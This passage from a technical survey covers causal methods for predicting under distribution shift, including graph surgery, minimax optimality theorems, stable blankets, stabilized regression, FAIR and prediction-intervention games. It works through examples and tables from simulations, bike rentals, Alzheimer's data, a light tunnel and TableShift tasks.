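Surgery drops the changing factor and keeps the other. In the aspirin example, this leaves P(C | Y, A), which the method rescales so that it sums to one over the values of Y. The prediction becomes A + C, with error −e_C, so its risk is 1 under any change to the equations for Y and A. By contrast, the earlier predictor (2/3)(A + C) has a risk of 3.33 if the effect of smoking on Y rises from 1 to 5.

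The new predictor has a higher risk in training, 1 instead of 0.67, because it does not use how common each level of severity was. Rescaling treats all values of Y as equally likely in advance. In the earlier label-shift example with two equally spread groups, this gives the minimax threshold of 0. With unequal spreads, the two groups would generally have different error rates, so the rule would not be minimax. The approach also needs at least one observed effect of Y whose mechanism stays the same.

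### When no formula exists

Graph surgery fails in the confounded example if X is mutable. The method requires the causal function, which is the mean of Y when an intervention sets X, and the Gaussian training data do not identify it. X is the only covariate and Y has no observed effects, so there are no alternatives to search.

In larger graphs, conditioning on fewer covariates or also intervening on Y may give a quantity that has a formula. Subbaswamy and colleagues give a graph in which the training data determine neither version of the distribution of Y under an intervention on the mutable variable, but do determine how a variable caused by Y responds to interventions on both Y and the mutable variable.

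The problem may still be solvable when the search fails. The ID algorithm assumes nothing about the shape of the equations, so it would fail even if the analyst had an instrument for X. If the equation for Y is assumed to be linear, the instrument would identify the causal slope. Without such an assumption, the analyst can try to measure the hidden cause or settle for a bound on the risk, as in partial transportability.

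### Two optimality theorems

A stable predictor is not necessarily minimax. In the aspirin example, the constant 0 is stable, but its risk is three times that of the surgery estimator. Subbaswamy and colleagues give two conditions under which the surgery estimator that conditions on all the non-mutable covariates is minimax for squared error among continuous functions. Both require that the training data identify P(Y | Z, do(M)), where Z now contains all these covariates.

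Theorem 3 applies if this distribution equals an ordinary conditional distribution P(Y | W) for some set W of covariates. Surgery then reduces to predicting from an invariant set, and the same proof applies. The chain example satisfies this condition. The surgery predictor is X1 if X2 is mutable and 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 if X1 is mutable. Both agree with the earlier results.

Theorem 4 applies if the distribution does not depend on the values of M. The main example is the front-door graph. Suppose a doctor's choice of treatment M changes a blood marker Z, the marker affects the outcome Y, and a hidden H affects both M and Y. No set of covariates is invariant here, but the surgery estimator is identified:

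f(z) = Σ_m P(m) E[Y | m, z].

It averages over the treatments given in training, whatever treatment the patient received.

But this theorem needs a further condition. Let H be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let M be 0 or 1, and let Z equal M with probability 0.9 and 1 − M otherwise. Let Y be H plus noise with mean zero. The noise has variance 10 when Z = 1 and H = 1 or when Z = 0 and H = −1, and is zero otherwise. Setting M by intervention makes Z independent of H, so the surgery estimator predicts 0.

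If a coin toss decides the treatment, this predictor has a risk of 6. If instead doctors choose M = 1 exactly when H = 1, the noisy combinations occur 90% of the time and the risk is 10. The rule 2Z − 1 has a risk of at most 9.4 under any treatment policy, so surgery is not minimax. The proof of Theorem 4 treats the estimator's risk as unchanged when M no longer depends on H, but here it falls from 10 to 6.

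### Why constant risk matters

The aspirin example satisfies neither theorem's condition, because its surgery estimator depends on A and is not an ordinary conditional mean. The estimator is still minimax. When w = 0, the dose is unrelated to smoking, and no predictor has lower risk than (2/3)(A + C). This predictor's risk is 0.67 for every w, so no other predictor can have a smaller worst-case risk.

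The argument extends well beyond this example. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, prove that in linear Gaussian models a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment, and that no predictor beats the best stable one in the environment where all the unstable coefficients are zero. The best stable predictor is therefore minimax if the intervention class includes that environment.

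The same paper describes a more precise operation than surgery, which cuts all the influences on a variable even if only one is unstable. This operation uses a counterfactual, the value the variable would have had without the unstable influence, and keeps the others. Estimating the counterfactual requires stronger assumptions, including a known form for the equations.

### Tests on simulated data and bike rentals

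Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated data from the aspirin graph with random coefficients. They trained surgery on 1,000 records from one environment, and trained OLS and the invariant-set search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues on 10,000 records from ten environments. They varied the influence of smoking on aspirin use across 100 test environments and repeated the whole experiment 500 times.

OLS did better than surgery close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly farther from them. Surgery was the only method that was stable in all repetitions. The invariant-set search should have chosen the empty set, but in 70% of the repetitions it kept all the covariates, which made it equivalent to OLS. In a second experiment, the influence of smoking on cancer changed instead, so no invariant set exists. Surgery was again the only stable method.

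In these simulations, surgery used the correct graph. The true graph for the bike-rental data is unknown, so Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed one. They assumed that unrecorded seasonal factors affect both the weather and the number of rentals, and that temperature, humidity and wind speed are mutable. In each of two years, they tested on each season after training on the other three. The averages and maxima below are calculated from the resulting eight results for each method.

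| Method | Average mean squared error over eight test seasons | Largest error of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | 33.9 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression | 33.5 | 46.7 |
| Invariant-set search | 38.3 | 48.2 |
| Surgery | 34.7 | 54.8 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight seasons but the largest error of any method in any season, so these results only weakly support a method designed for the worst case.

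Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria later divided the same data by month and found the surgery estimator highly unstable. They concluded that the assumed graph or the list of mutable variables may be wrong, and that the equation for rentals probably changes over time.

They also compared two random forests on the seasonal data. One used all four weather covariates, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which the invariant-set search had suggested. In new seasons, the forest with all covariates had the lower average error, 51 compared with 58, but its errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the other forest. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the smaller set, because the search had used held-out data from all the seasons.

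### Which stable variables to use

Step 6 of graph surgery selects the predictor with the smallest error on training data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, asked whether this choice also gives the smallest worst-case risk. They assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the equation for Y never changes. The covariates then divide into mutable variables M and stable variables S, and each subset S′ of S gives a predictor

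f_S′(x) = E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)].

Using the whole stable set S keeps the most information, and Theorem 4.1 gives a condition under which this choice also has the smallest worst-case risk within this family. The condition is that Y does not directly affect any descendant of the mutable variables that it affects directly. Liu and colleagues show that this condition holds exactly when the predictor for the whole stable set reduces to an ordinary conditional mean, which is the case that Theorem 3 of the surgery paper covers.

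### A smaller set with a lower worst-case risk

The condition fails in the graph with arrows Y → X_m, X_m → X_s and Y → X_s, where X_m is mutable. For example, Y could be a disease that 10% of patients have, X_m the laboratory that tests a patient's sample, and X_s the test result. The good laboratory detects every case but also reports a positive result for one in nine healthy patients. The faulty laboratory reports positive or negative at random. Hospitals may choose the laboratory in any way, including based on signs of the disease.

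The laboratories themselves don't change, so X_s is stable. The predictor for the whole stable set gives a disease probability of

- 0.5 after a positive result from the good laboratory,
- 0 after a negative result from the good laboratory,
- 0.1 after any result from the faulty one.

The predictor for the empty subset ignores the result and always gives 0.1.

| How hospitals choose the laboratory | Risk with the test result | Risk without it |
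|---|---|---|
| Everyone to the good one | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| By coin toss | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Everyone to the faulty one | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sick patients to the faulty one, healthy patients to the good one | 0.106 | 0.09 |

In the last row, every sick patient gets a probability of only 0.1, while one in nine healthy patients gets 0.5. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.106 with the test result and 0.09 without it. If hospitals chose by coin toss in training, graph surgery would select the predictor that uses the test result, because its training error is lower.

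The constant 0.1 is minimax among all predictors here. If every sample goes to the faulty laboratory, the data contain no information about the disease, so no predictor can have a risk below 0.09. (The appendix of Liu and colleagues gives other numbers for the same graph, but they contain a misprint, with two different values for one probability.)

### Why the theorem on invariant sets still holds

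The earlier theorem shows that the conditional mean given any invariant set is minimax for its own class of distributions. The theorem does not apply to the predictor that uses the test result, because the laboratory and the result together are not an invariant set. After a positive result from the good laboratory, the probability of disease is 0.5 if hospitals choose by coin toss, but 0 if they send only healthy patients there. 0.5 is the probability under a hypothetical intervention on the laboratory, and it is the correct conditional probability only when the choice of laboratory is unrelated to the disease.

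The empty set, by contrast, is invariant, because the share of sick patients is always 10%. By the theorem, always predicting 0.1 is minimax over all distributions with that share. The hospitals' possible policies produce only some of these distributions, but the constant prediction is still minimax because under one possible policy the faulty laboratory tests everyone.

The theorem's proof would not work for the larger set either. It would need a policy under which the constant 0.1 has a risk of at least 0.106, but the constant has a risk of 0.09 under every policy.

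### Finding the best subset

When the graphical condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each subset and choose the subset with the lowest. Their Theorem 4.8 simplifies this task: for a given predictor, the worst-case environment makes each mutable variable a deterministic function of its causal parents. This is because the risk is an average over the values of the mutable variable, so putting all the probability on the most harmful value cannot lower it. In the laboratory example, the function assigns sick patients to the faulty laboratory and healthy patients to the good one.

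The method represents this function with a neural network and trains it to maximize the predictor's error. It also needs a model of how each affected variable depends on its parents in order to simulate an intervention. The training data identify these quantities under three conditions: there are no hidden confounders, the statistical independences in the data match the graph, and every mutable mechanism differs between at least two training environments. The estimated risk may be too low if the network does not find the most harmful function.

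Trying every subset quickly becomes infeasible, but many subsets are equivalent. Two subsets give the same predictor if, once an intervention sets M and the variables they share are known, their other variables carry no further information about Y. Liu and colleagues therefore search over groups of equivalent subsets. The number of groups grows much more slowly than the number of subsets if the graph consists mainly of a few long chains.

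The selected predictor is the best only within the family f_S′. Suppose the faulty laboratory in the example is slightly informative, reporting a positive result for 80% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones. The method still selects the constant 0.1, which has a worst-case risk of 0.09, because using the result gives a worst-case risk of 0.101. But the following probabilities, which do not belong to the family, have a worst-case risk of 0.087.

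| Laboratory | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.132 | 0.096 |
| Faulty | 0.154 | 0.046 |

They also use the test result, but much more cautiously than the predictor for the whole stable set. Kühne and colleagues similarly note that methods that search such a family may select a predictor that is not worst-case optimal in their setting.

### Results on simulated data and Alzheimer's disease

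Liu and colleagues tested their method on two simulated models, one that satisfies the graphical condition and one that violates it. Each model had 20 environments with 100 records each, half for training and half for testing.

They also used data on 757 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The task was to predict a questionnaire score that measures how well a person manages everyday activities, using the volumes of 22 brain regions and three other covariates. The environments were seven age groups, randomly split three times into four for training and three for testing. The next table gives the largest mean squared error over the test environments, averaged over the repetitions.

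| Method | Condition holds | Condition fails | Alzheimer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all covariates | 1.336 | 1.861 | 1.399 |
| Invariant-set search | 1.211 | 1.254 | 1.165 |
| Anchor regression | 0.938 | 1.377 | 1.138 |
| Surgery, subset chosen by training error | 0.926 | 1.101 | 1.069 |
| Subset chosen by estimated worst-case risk | 0.926 | 1.079 | 0.890 |

When the condition holds, graph surgery and the new method have the same error, as the theory predicts. When it fails, the new method has lower error, but in the simulation the gain of 0.022 is small compared with the variation between repetitions.

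The gain on the Alzheimer's data is much larger, about 17%. The graph that Liu and colleagues estimated from these data violates the condition, because the score directly affects a region that is also a descendant of a mutable one. They searched 25,307 groups instead of about 33.5 million subsets, which cut the search time from an estimated 6.4 years to 42 hours. Among the subsets they compared, those with low error on held-out training data tended to have high worst-case error on the test groups, so graph surgery's selection rule was misleading here.

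Three random splits of seven age groups are little evidence for a claim about worst cases, and the smallest group had only 27 people. The estimated graph also treats the questionnaire score as a cause of changes in the brain, which makes sense only if the score is a proxy for the disease itself. If the disease affects the brain in ways that the score does not capture, it is a hidden confounder, and the method assumes there are none.

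## Stable blankets: adding effects of the outcome that nobody can change

When interventions can change the covariates but not the equation for Y, predicting from the causal parents alone is safe but often leaves out useful information. An effect of Y can make predictions more accurate without making them less stable, as long as no intervention changes how that effect arises. The stable blanket is the set of covariates that includes such effects.

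To see the gain, add a third covariate to the chain example:

Y = X1 + e_Y, X2 = Y + e_2, X3 = Y + e_3.

Y is again the severity of an illness, X1 an exposure and X2 a symptom that patients report. X3 could be a blood marker that nobody can manipulate. Interventions may change the equations for X1 and X2 in any way.

| Covariates | Predictor | Risk in training | Risk if noise of variance v replaces X2 |
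|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | X1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable blanket | 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | (X1 + X2 + X3)/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 + 0.11v |

Adding the blood marker halves the risk of the causal predictor, and the risk stays at 0.5 under every allowed intervention.

### Two blankets in one graph

The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest set of covariates that makes all the others uninformative about Y. In a graph without hidden variables or feedback loops, it consists of Y's parents, Y's children (the variables that Y affects directly) and the children's other parents. In any single environment, no predictor has lower risk than the conditional mean of Y given the Markov blanket.

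The Markov blanket may contain children of Y that interventions can change. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the stable blanket, which excludes them. The analyst first discards every child of Y that interventions can change directly, and all of that child's descendants. Kühne and colleagues call the discarded variables forbidden descendants. The stable blanket is the Markov blanket of Y among the remaining variables.

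Their main example has five covariates and the following arrows:

- X2 → X1, X1 → Y and X2 → Y
- Y → X3, Y → X4 and X2 → X4
- X4 → X5

Interventions may change X1 and X4. The parents of Y are X1 and X2, and the Markov blanket also includes X3 and X4. X4 is a child of Y that interventions can change, so X4 and its descendant X5 are forbidden. This leaves X1, X2 and X3 as the stable blanket. X1 stays because interventions on it change only how often its values occur, not how Y depends on X1.

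If no intervention acts on the covariates, the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket. If interventions can act on every covariate, the stable blanket contains only the outcome's parents.

### Lower risk in every environment

Pfister and colleagues compared the stable blanket with all other sets of covariates for which the conditional mean of Y is the same in every environment. They proved that none of these sets gives a smaller squared error on average over the environments. The error in one environment could still be large even if the average is small.

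Lemma 2 of Kühne and colleagues closes this gap. It states that in every environment, the stable-blanket predictor has the smallest risk among all functions of the covariates that are not forbidden descendants. The lemma also holds for the log loss and other losses for which the expected outcome is the best prediction.

The proof has two steps. First, the covariates that are not forbidden form an invariant set, so the conditional mean of Y given all of them is the same function in every environment. Second, given the stable blanket, the rest of these covariates contain no further information about Y, so this function is the stable-blanket predictor. This makes it the best predictor from the permitted covariates in each environment, and in particular it is never worse than the predictor that uses only the parents.

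The lemma does not cover predictors that use forbidden descendants. In the example above, the predictor with all three covariates has the lowest risk in the training distribution, and it may still have the lowest risk if interventions are weak.

### When the stable blanket is minimax

Theorem 5 of Kühne and colleagues gives two conditions under which the stable-blanket predictor has the smallest worst-case risk of all predictors, including those that use forbidden descendants. The more general condition requires that for every environment e in the class, there is another environment e′ in which

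- the stable blanket has the same distribution as in e, and
- the forbidden descendants contain no information about Y beyond what the other covariates contain.

The proof compares the stable-blanket predictor with any other predictor. In e′, the stable-blanket predictor is the best predictor from all covariates, so the other predictor's risk there is at least as high. The stable-blanket predictor has the same risk in e′ as in e, because Y and the stable blanket have the same joint distribution in both. The other predictor's worst-case risk is therefore at least the stable-blanket predictor's risk in e. This holds for every e, so the other predictor's worst-case risk is at least the stable-blanket predictor's worst-case risk.

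The other condition is stricter but easier to check. Interventions must be able to replace all the children of Y that they act on with independent noise without changing the other equations. Any child of Y that descends from one of these children must also be open to intervention. Liu and colleagues used a similar graphical condition to choose among stable sets. Kühne and colleagues give the example of a health outcome whose children are sensor readings and questionnaire answers, where someone could manipulate each reading or answer without affecting the others.

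These conditions fail if interventions are too weak to make the forbidden descendants useless. In the blood marker example, suppose interventions can only add an independent shift to X2 with mean square up to u. The minimax predictor then gives X2 a weight of 1/(3 + 2u) and has a worst-case risk of (1 + u)/(3 + 2u). For u = 1, the weight is 0.2 and the risk is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the stable blanket. As u grows, the risk approaches 0.5. The paper covers this limit with a further result, which shows that the stable blanket is also minimax if the best achievable risk under some sequence of ever stronger interventions gets arbitrarily close to the stable blanket's risk.

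### A forbidden covariate that stays informative

A forbidden descendant sometimes remains informative even under the strongest intervention. Example 7 of Kühne and colleagues has the same graph as the laboratory example in the previous section and can be described with the same story. Half of the patients have a disease, Y. Hospitals may again choose the laboratory, X2, in any way, and X1 is the test result. Laboratory 0 always reports the correct result, and laboratory 1 reports the wrong result with probability p < 1/2.

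Interventions change X2, and X1 is a descendant of X2, so both covariates are forbidden. The stable blanket is therefore empty, and its predictor always gives a probability of 0.5, with a Brier risk of 1/4. The following predictor uses both covariates.

| Laboratory | Probability of disease after a negative result | After a positive result | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | p | 1 − p | p(1 − p) |

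Its risk is the share of patients whose samples go to laboratory 1, multiplied by p(1 − p). This is at most p(1 − p) and always below 1/4. For p = 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.09. If hospitals can send every sample to laboratory 1, no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk.

Theorem 5 does not apply because no choice of laboratory makes the test result useless. If p were one half, laboratory 1 would report results at random, and the constant prediction would be minimax, as it was with the faulty laboratory in the previous section.

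For any graph that violates the graphical condition, Kühne and colleagues can construct a linear model with that graph in which some predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment. The construction takes a child of Y that interventions do not change directly and subtracts the contributions of its other parents. The remainder is a multiple of Y plus noise, and its relation to Y is the same in every environment. The surgery estimator in the aspirin example corrects the pain score in the same way.

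But a violation does not prove that the stable blanket is suboptimal, because for any graph there is a model in which the parents determine Y exactly and the stable blanket predicts without error. So although some graphs guarantee that the stable blanket is minimax, no graph rules it out.

### Choosing by training error

Graph surgery includes the stable blanket among its candidates but may not choose it, because it selects by training error. Kühne and colleagues show why this matters in a second example with the laboratory graph. Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. X1 is a coin toss when X2 = 0 and indicates whether Y is at least 0 when X2 = 1.

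The search has two candidates. The stable-blanket predictor always predicts 0. The other candidate predicts 0 when X2 = 0. When X2 = 1, it predicts 0.5 if X1 = 1 and −1 if X1 = 0.

| Environment | When X2 is 1 | Error of the candidate that uses X1 and X2 | Error of the constant 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | In 75% of cases with Y = −1 or 1, and 25% with Y = 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| First new environment | Exactly when Y = 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
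| Second new environment | Never | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Graph surgery selects the candidate with a training error of 1/4, whose worst-case error is 3/4 instead of 2/3. In the first new environment, this candidate predicts 0.5 for every case with Y = 0 and has no advantage in the other cases.

The second new environment makes both covariates uninformative, so the constant is minimax by Theorem 5.

### When people respond to the predictor

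So far, the intervention class has been fixed in advance. In a prediction-intervention game, the analyst first chooses a predictor, and a second player then chooses the intervention that best serves their own objective. The second player could be the insurer's customers from the first section, who want a low premium and have no interest in making the insurer's error large.

Kühne and colleagues give credit scores as a real example. In the United States, an applicant's score can rise if someone adds them as an authorized user of an old, well-kept credit card account. Some companies sell such places to strangers, who never receive a card. This makes the applicant's record look better but does not change their ability to repay. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that adding one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher credit category.

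In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might violate a rule about accounts that spouses share, it reduced their weight instead. Leaving the accounts out makes no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but it makes scores less accurate for applicants with at most two accounts of their own.

For any predictor, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the risk in the game, whatever the second player's objective. The two risks are equal if the second player tries to maximize the analyst's error. For other objectives, the bound can be loose, and the best predictor depends on the objective.

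Theorem 3 compares the stable blanket with the parents without solving the whole game. The stable blanket is at least as good for the analyst if the second player

- maximizes the analyst's error, or
- maximizes or minimizes the average prediction, minus a cost of the intervention that does not depend on the predictor.

The first case follows from Lemma 2. In the second case, both predictors are conditional means given invariant sets, so under any intervention their average prediction equals the average of Y. The second player therefore ranks the interventions the same way for both predictors and chooses the same one. By Lemma 2, the stable blanket's risk under that intervention is no higher than the other predictor's.

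The order can reverse if the second player has a different objective. Suppose the second player wants to minimize the average squared prediction and can set X1 to 0 or 1. Y is 1 with probability 1/2 if X1 = 0 and with probability 1/3 if X1 = 1. X2 equals Y if X1 = 1 and is 0 otherwise. The stable blanket consists of X1 and X2, which predict Y perfectly when X1 = 1.

| Predictor | Average squared prediction, X1 = 0 | Same for X1 = 1 | Choice | Analyst's risk |
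|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (X1) | 1/4 | 1/9 | X1 = 1 | 2/9 |
| Stable blanket (X1 and X2) | 1/4 | 1/3 | X1 = 0 | 1/4 |

The stable blanket is at least as accurate as the parent under either choice. But its accuracy at X1 = 1 makes that choice unattractive to the second player, so the analyst ends up with the larger error.

A predictor with a poor worst-case risk can also do well in the game. Let Y be standard Gaussian, and let the same shift of −1 enter two covariates:

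X1 = Y − 1 + e_1, X2 = −1 + e_2.

The predictor (X1 − X2)/3 cancels the shift and has a risk of 2/3, but its risk rises to 4/3 if an intervention replaces X1 by standard Gaussian noise. The stable blanket is empty, and its predictor has a risk of 1 in both cases, so its worst-case risk is lower. But the intervention would raise the average of (X1 − X2)/3 from 0 to 1/3. A player who wants a low prediction would not choose this intervention, so the analyst would do better with (X1 − X2)/3.

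In practice, many people respond individually, each knowing their own covariates. Kühne and colleagues show that the analyst can treat them as a single player who chooses new equations for the whole population. These equations may use covariates that did not influence the changed variable in training. The stable blanket stays the same as long as the graph still has no loops and the new inputs include neither Y nor a forbidden descendant. The analyst can then determine it from the training graph without guessing how people will respond.

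### Finding the set without the graph

If the analyst knows the graph and which variables interventions can change, a single training distribution identifies the stable-blanket predictor within the range of the training data, because the predictor is an ordinary conditional mean.

Without the graph, the analyst can search for invariant sets across several training environments. The search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues keeps only one set, so one mistake by the invariance test can change the predictor completely. Stabilized regression, the method of Pfister and colleagues, reduces this risk by averaging:

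1. For each set of covariates, measure how stable the regression of Y on this set is across environments. Keep the sets above a threshold.
2. Measure how accurately each remaining set predicts Y, and drop those that predict clearly worse than the best one.
3. Fit a regression for each set that is left, and average their predictions with equal weights.

Kühne and colleagues adapted the method to binary outcomes and called this version stabilized classification. They set the accuracy threshold by resampling the training data to see how much the best set's score varies by chance.

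Pfister and colleagues need two assumptions for this type of search to recover the stable blanket. First, every independence in the data must reflect the graph rather than a coincidental cancellation. Second, if the interventions make the relation between Y and a set of variables unstable, the conditional mean of Y given that set must differ between the observed environments. The second assumption fails in the blood marker example if X2's equation is the same in all training environments. Kühne and colleagues therefore call the selected sets proxies for the stable blanket.

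Strong training interventions can make the search unnecessary. Pfister and colleagues prove that, in linear models, pooled OLS gives every covariate outside the stable blanket a weight that approaches zero as the training shifts grow. In the example, X2 has an OLS weight of 1/(3 + 2u) when its training shift has variance u. Stabilized regression is therefore most useful when the training interventions are weaker than the later ones.

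Pfister and colleagues used the distinction between stable and unstable covariates to search for genes with related functions. They had 315 measurements of protein levels for 3,939 genes in the livers of mice on low-fat or high-fat diets, and used one gene involved in making cholesterol as the outcome. Many of the genes the method selected with high confidence belonged to the same biological pathway or a neighbouring one. The method also indicated which relations differed between diets. These results support using the method to generate hypotheses, but they do not test prediction under new interventions.

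### How strict the invariance criterion is

*Invariant risk minimization*, a well-known alternative from 2019, looks for a representation of the covariates for which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. Kühne and colleagues show that this requirement can be too weak if the loss is the share of wrong classifications.

In their example, a binary cause X1 predicts Y correctly 75% of the time in every environment. X2 is a copy of Y with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in the three training environments. Predicting that Y equals X2 is the best classifier based on X2 in all three, so X2 passes. If the error rate later rises to 80%, this classifier is right only 20% of the time. A test of the conditional distribution would have rejected X2, because the probability of Y = 1 given X2 already differs between the training environments. Using squared error as the loss would also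 reveal this difference.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, build the stricter comparison into the training of the predictor. Their method, FAIR (focused adversarial invariance regularization), trains a predictor g against an adversary that looks for patterns in its errors. For squared error, g minimizes

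Σ_e E_e[(Y − g(X))²] + γ Σ_e max_h E_e[(Y − g(X)) h(X) − h(X)²/2].

The adversary chooses a separate function h in each environment, but h may use only the covariates S that g uses. The best h is E_e[Y | X_S] − g(X), so the second part of the objective becomes

(γ/2) Σ_e E_e[(g(X) − E_e[Y | X_S])²].

This penalty is zero only if, in every environment, g equals the conditional mean of Y given the covariates that g uses. If γ is large enough, any predictor with a positive penalty does worse than an invariant one.

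In the blood-marker example with two training environments, one is unshifted and the other has a shift of variance 3 in X2. Pooled OLS has the smallest total risk, 5/6, among linear predictors with all three covariates. Its weight on X2 is 1/6, but the best weights in the two environments are 1/3 and 1/9, so its penalty is γ/36. The stable-blanket predictor has a total risk of 1 and no penalty, so its sum of risk and penalty is lower than that of pooled OLS when γ exceeds 6.

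FAIR requires that, for every set of covariates that predicts better than the target set, the conditional mean of Y given that set differs between training environments. Otherwise, the penalty cannot exclude that set. The noise in Y may vary between environments, because only the conditional mean matters.

Gu and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough, and that a version of FAIR with neural networks can learn the invariant function about as efficiently as a regression given the right covariates. When the environments differ in too few ways to identify the direct causes of Y, FAIR finds a set that they call pragmatic direct causes, which depends on the graph and on the variables that the interventions changed. In the two-environment example, the set that FAIR chooses from the data includes the blood marker, an effect of Y.

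### Simulated games

Kühne and colleagues simulated games on the five-covariate graph described above, which includes X1 → Y and Y → X4. The second player could shift X1 and X4 by at most b, and wanted either to maximize the analyst's error or to minimize the average prediction.

In the linear version, the equations give the exact errors when a player wants low predictions. The player's best strategy is to lower both X1 and X4 by b. Lowering X1 also lowers Y, and every predictor accounts for this. Lowering X4 doesn't change Y and adds error only to the predictor that uses X4.

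| Covariates | Error at b = 0 | Error at b = 0.5 | Error at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents: X1, X2 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Stable blanket: X1, X2, X3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All five | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.345 |

With all five covariates, the analyst does best against weak interventions. The stable blanket becomes the better choice once b exceeds about 0.45.

A nonlinear version, in which neural networks learned the predictors from 50,000 observations, gave the same ranking under strong interventions. The errors of the parents and the stable blanket were no longer constant. The increase for the parents came entirely from estimation error, because the second player could move people to regions where the fitted function was inaccurate. About 80% of the increase for the stable blanket came from the data-generating model, since X3 is less informative about Y at some values of the other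 covariates than at others. Larger training samples made both predictors more stable but did not help the predictor with all five covariates.

### The light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also played the game on a physical device, the light tunnel that Berarducci and colleagues used. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines on sensors that measure infrared and visible light at three positions. The outcome Y was whether the infrared reading at the first position exceeded a threshold. The covariates were the three lamp settings and the four sensor readings at the second and third positions.

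The interventions changed only the sensor readings at the third position, through an extra infrared light and a rotating filter. The settings of the light and filter could depend on Y. In two of the three training environments, both were stronger when Y = 1, which made the third infrared reading a good predictor of Y. In the other, both were switched off.

The second player had 49 candidate environments, some of which reversed the training pattern. The player wanted the environment with the lowest average prediction, and estimated that average for each one from 500 measurements. Kühne and colleagues varied how many environments the player could choose from, starting with those closest to the training conditions, and computed the analyst's error on 500 further measurements.

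The player could lower the average prediction noticeably only when the analyst used all seven covariates. The predictor that used all seven had the largest error when the player could choose from many environments. Stabilized classification had the smallest error when the player had at least five to choose from. It selected a single set out of 128, the lamp settings and both readings at the second position, without any information about the graph.

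That set differs from the stable blanket of the graph an analyst would naturally draw. The device's developers published partial information about its causal structure, in which the lamp affects every sensor and the sensors do not affect each other. In this graph, the stable blanket contains only the lamp settings. The graph also implies that sensors at different positions are independent given the lamp settings. Statistical tests rejected this independence in most of the training environments, and in every comparison when Kühne and colleagues pooled the data.

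The developers had warned that a missing arrow does not rule out a hidden common cause. Kühne and colleagues suspect that background light reaches all the sensors. If so, the second position's readings contain information about the background light, and therefore about Y, that the lamp settings lack. The predictor that used only the lamp settings did have a larger error than the one that also used these readings, although both were stable. Here the wrong graph made the analyst too cautious. Omitting an arrow from the interventions to the second position would have been more dangerous, because the analyst would then have relied on readings that could change.

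### Hidden common causes and feedback

The original definition of the stable blanket requires that the analyst observe all common causes, so it does not cover unobserved background light that affects both Y and the sensors. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the definition to graphs with hidden variables. A covariate that shares a hidden cause with Y can be informative about Y even if it is neither a cause nor an effect of Y, so the Markov blanket grows. If interventions change such a covariate, its relation to Y may become unstable.

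The extended construction discards covariates until no unstable path from the interventions to Y remains, then takes the Markov blanket of Y among the remaining covariates. Kühne and colleagues show that Lemma 2 still holds for a given choice of discarded covariates. In the light tunnel, discarding the two readings at the third position leaves the set that stabilized classification found.

An invariant set may not exist. If interventions change a covariate that causes Y and also shares a hidden cause with Y, the analyst can neither use this covariate safely nor leave it out. This happens in the confounded example, where neither {X} nor the empty set is invariant.

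There may also be several ways to discard covariates, with no clear winner. Kühne and colleagues give the example

Y = e_Y, X1 = aY + e_1, X2 = S + e_2, X3 = X2 + e_3,

where S is a shift that differs between environments. All noises have variance 1. Hidden causes create a correlation of 0.5 between e_1 and e_2, and between e_Y and e_3. Both {X1} and {X2, X3} are invariant, but the set of all three is not. The graph is the same for every positive a, yet the better set depends on a.

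| Covariates | Risk if a = 2 | Risk if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| X1 and the difference X3 − X2 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

The predictor in the last row does better than the predictors based on either set. It uses X2 only to remove the shift from X3, so its relation to Y is the same in every environment. A search over sets of covariates cannot find this predictor, because the predictor depends on a particular combination of X2 and X3.

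Feedback loops require a different change. For example, prices affect supply and supply affects prices. Xiang treats all variables that affect each other as one unit and constructs the Markov and stable blankets from these units. A covariate with no direct link to Y can then be among the most informative. If there are loops but no hidden variables, a single smallest set is both informative and invariant. If there are both loops and hidden variables, the two constructions cannot simply be combined, and Xiang needs further conditions to guarantee that the relation between Y and the chosen set remains stable.

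## Shifts recorded in social, health and intensive-care data

In survey and hospital records, nobody chose the intervention class; the training data come from some regions or hospitals and the test data from others. The analyst rarely knows which equations differ between them. Comparing predictors on such data can indicate how often the theorems' assumptions hold, but it cannot refute the theorems.

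### Sixteen tasks with three sets of features

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used 16 classification tasks from social surveys, health records and education. Fourteen came from TableShift, a benchmark whose datasets are divided into domains such as regions, schools or insurance groups. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and measured accuracy both in those domains and in one held out from training. Five of the tasks illustrate the range.

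| Task | Held-out domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
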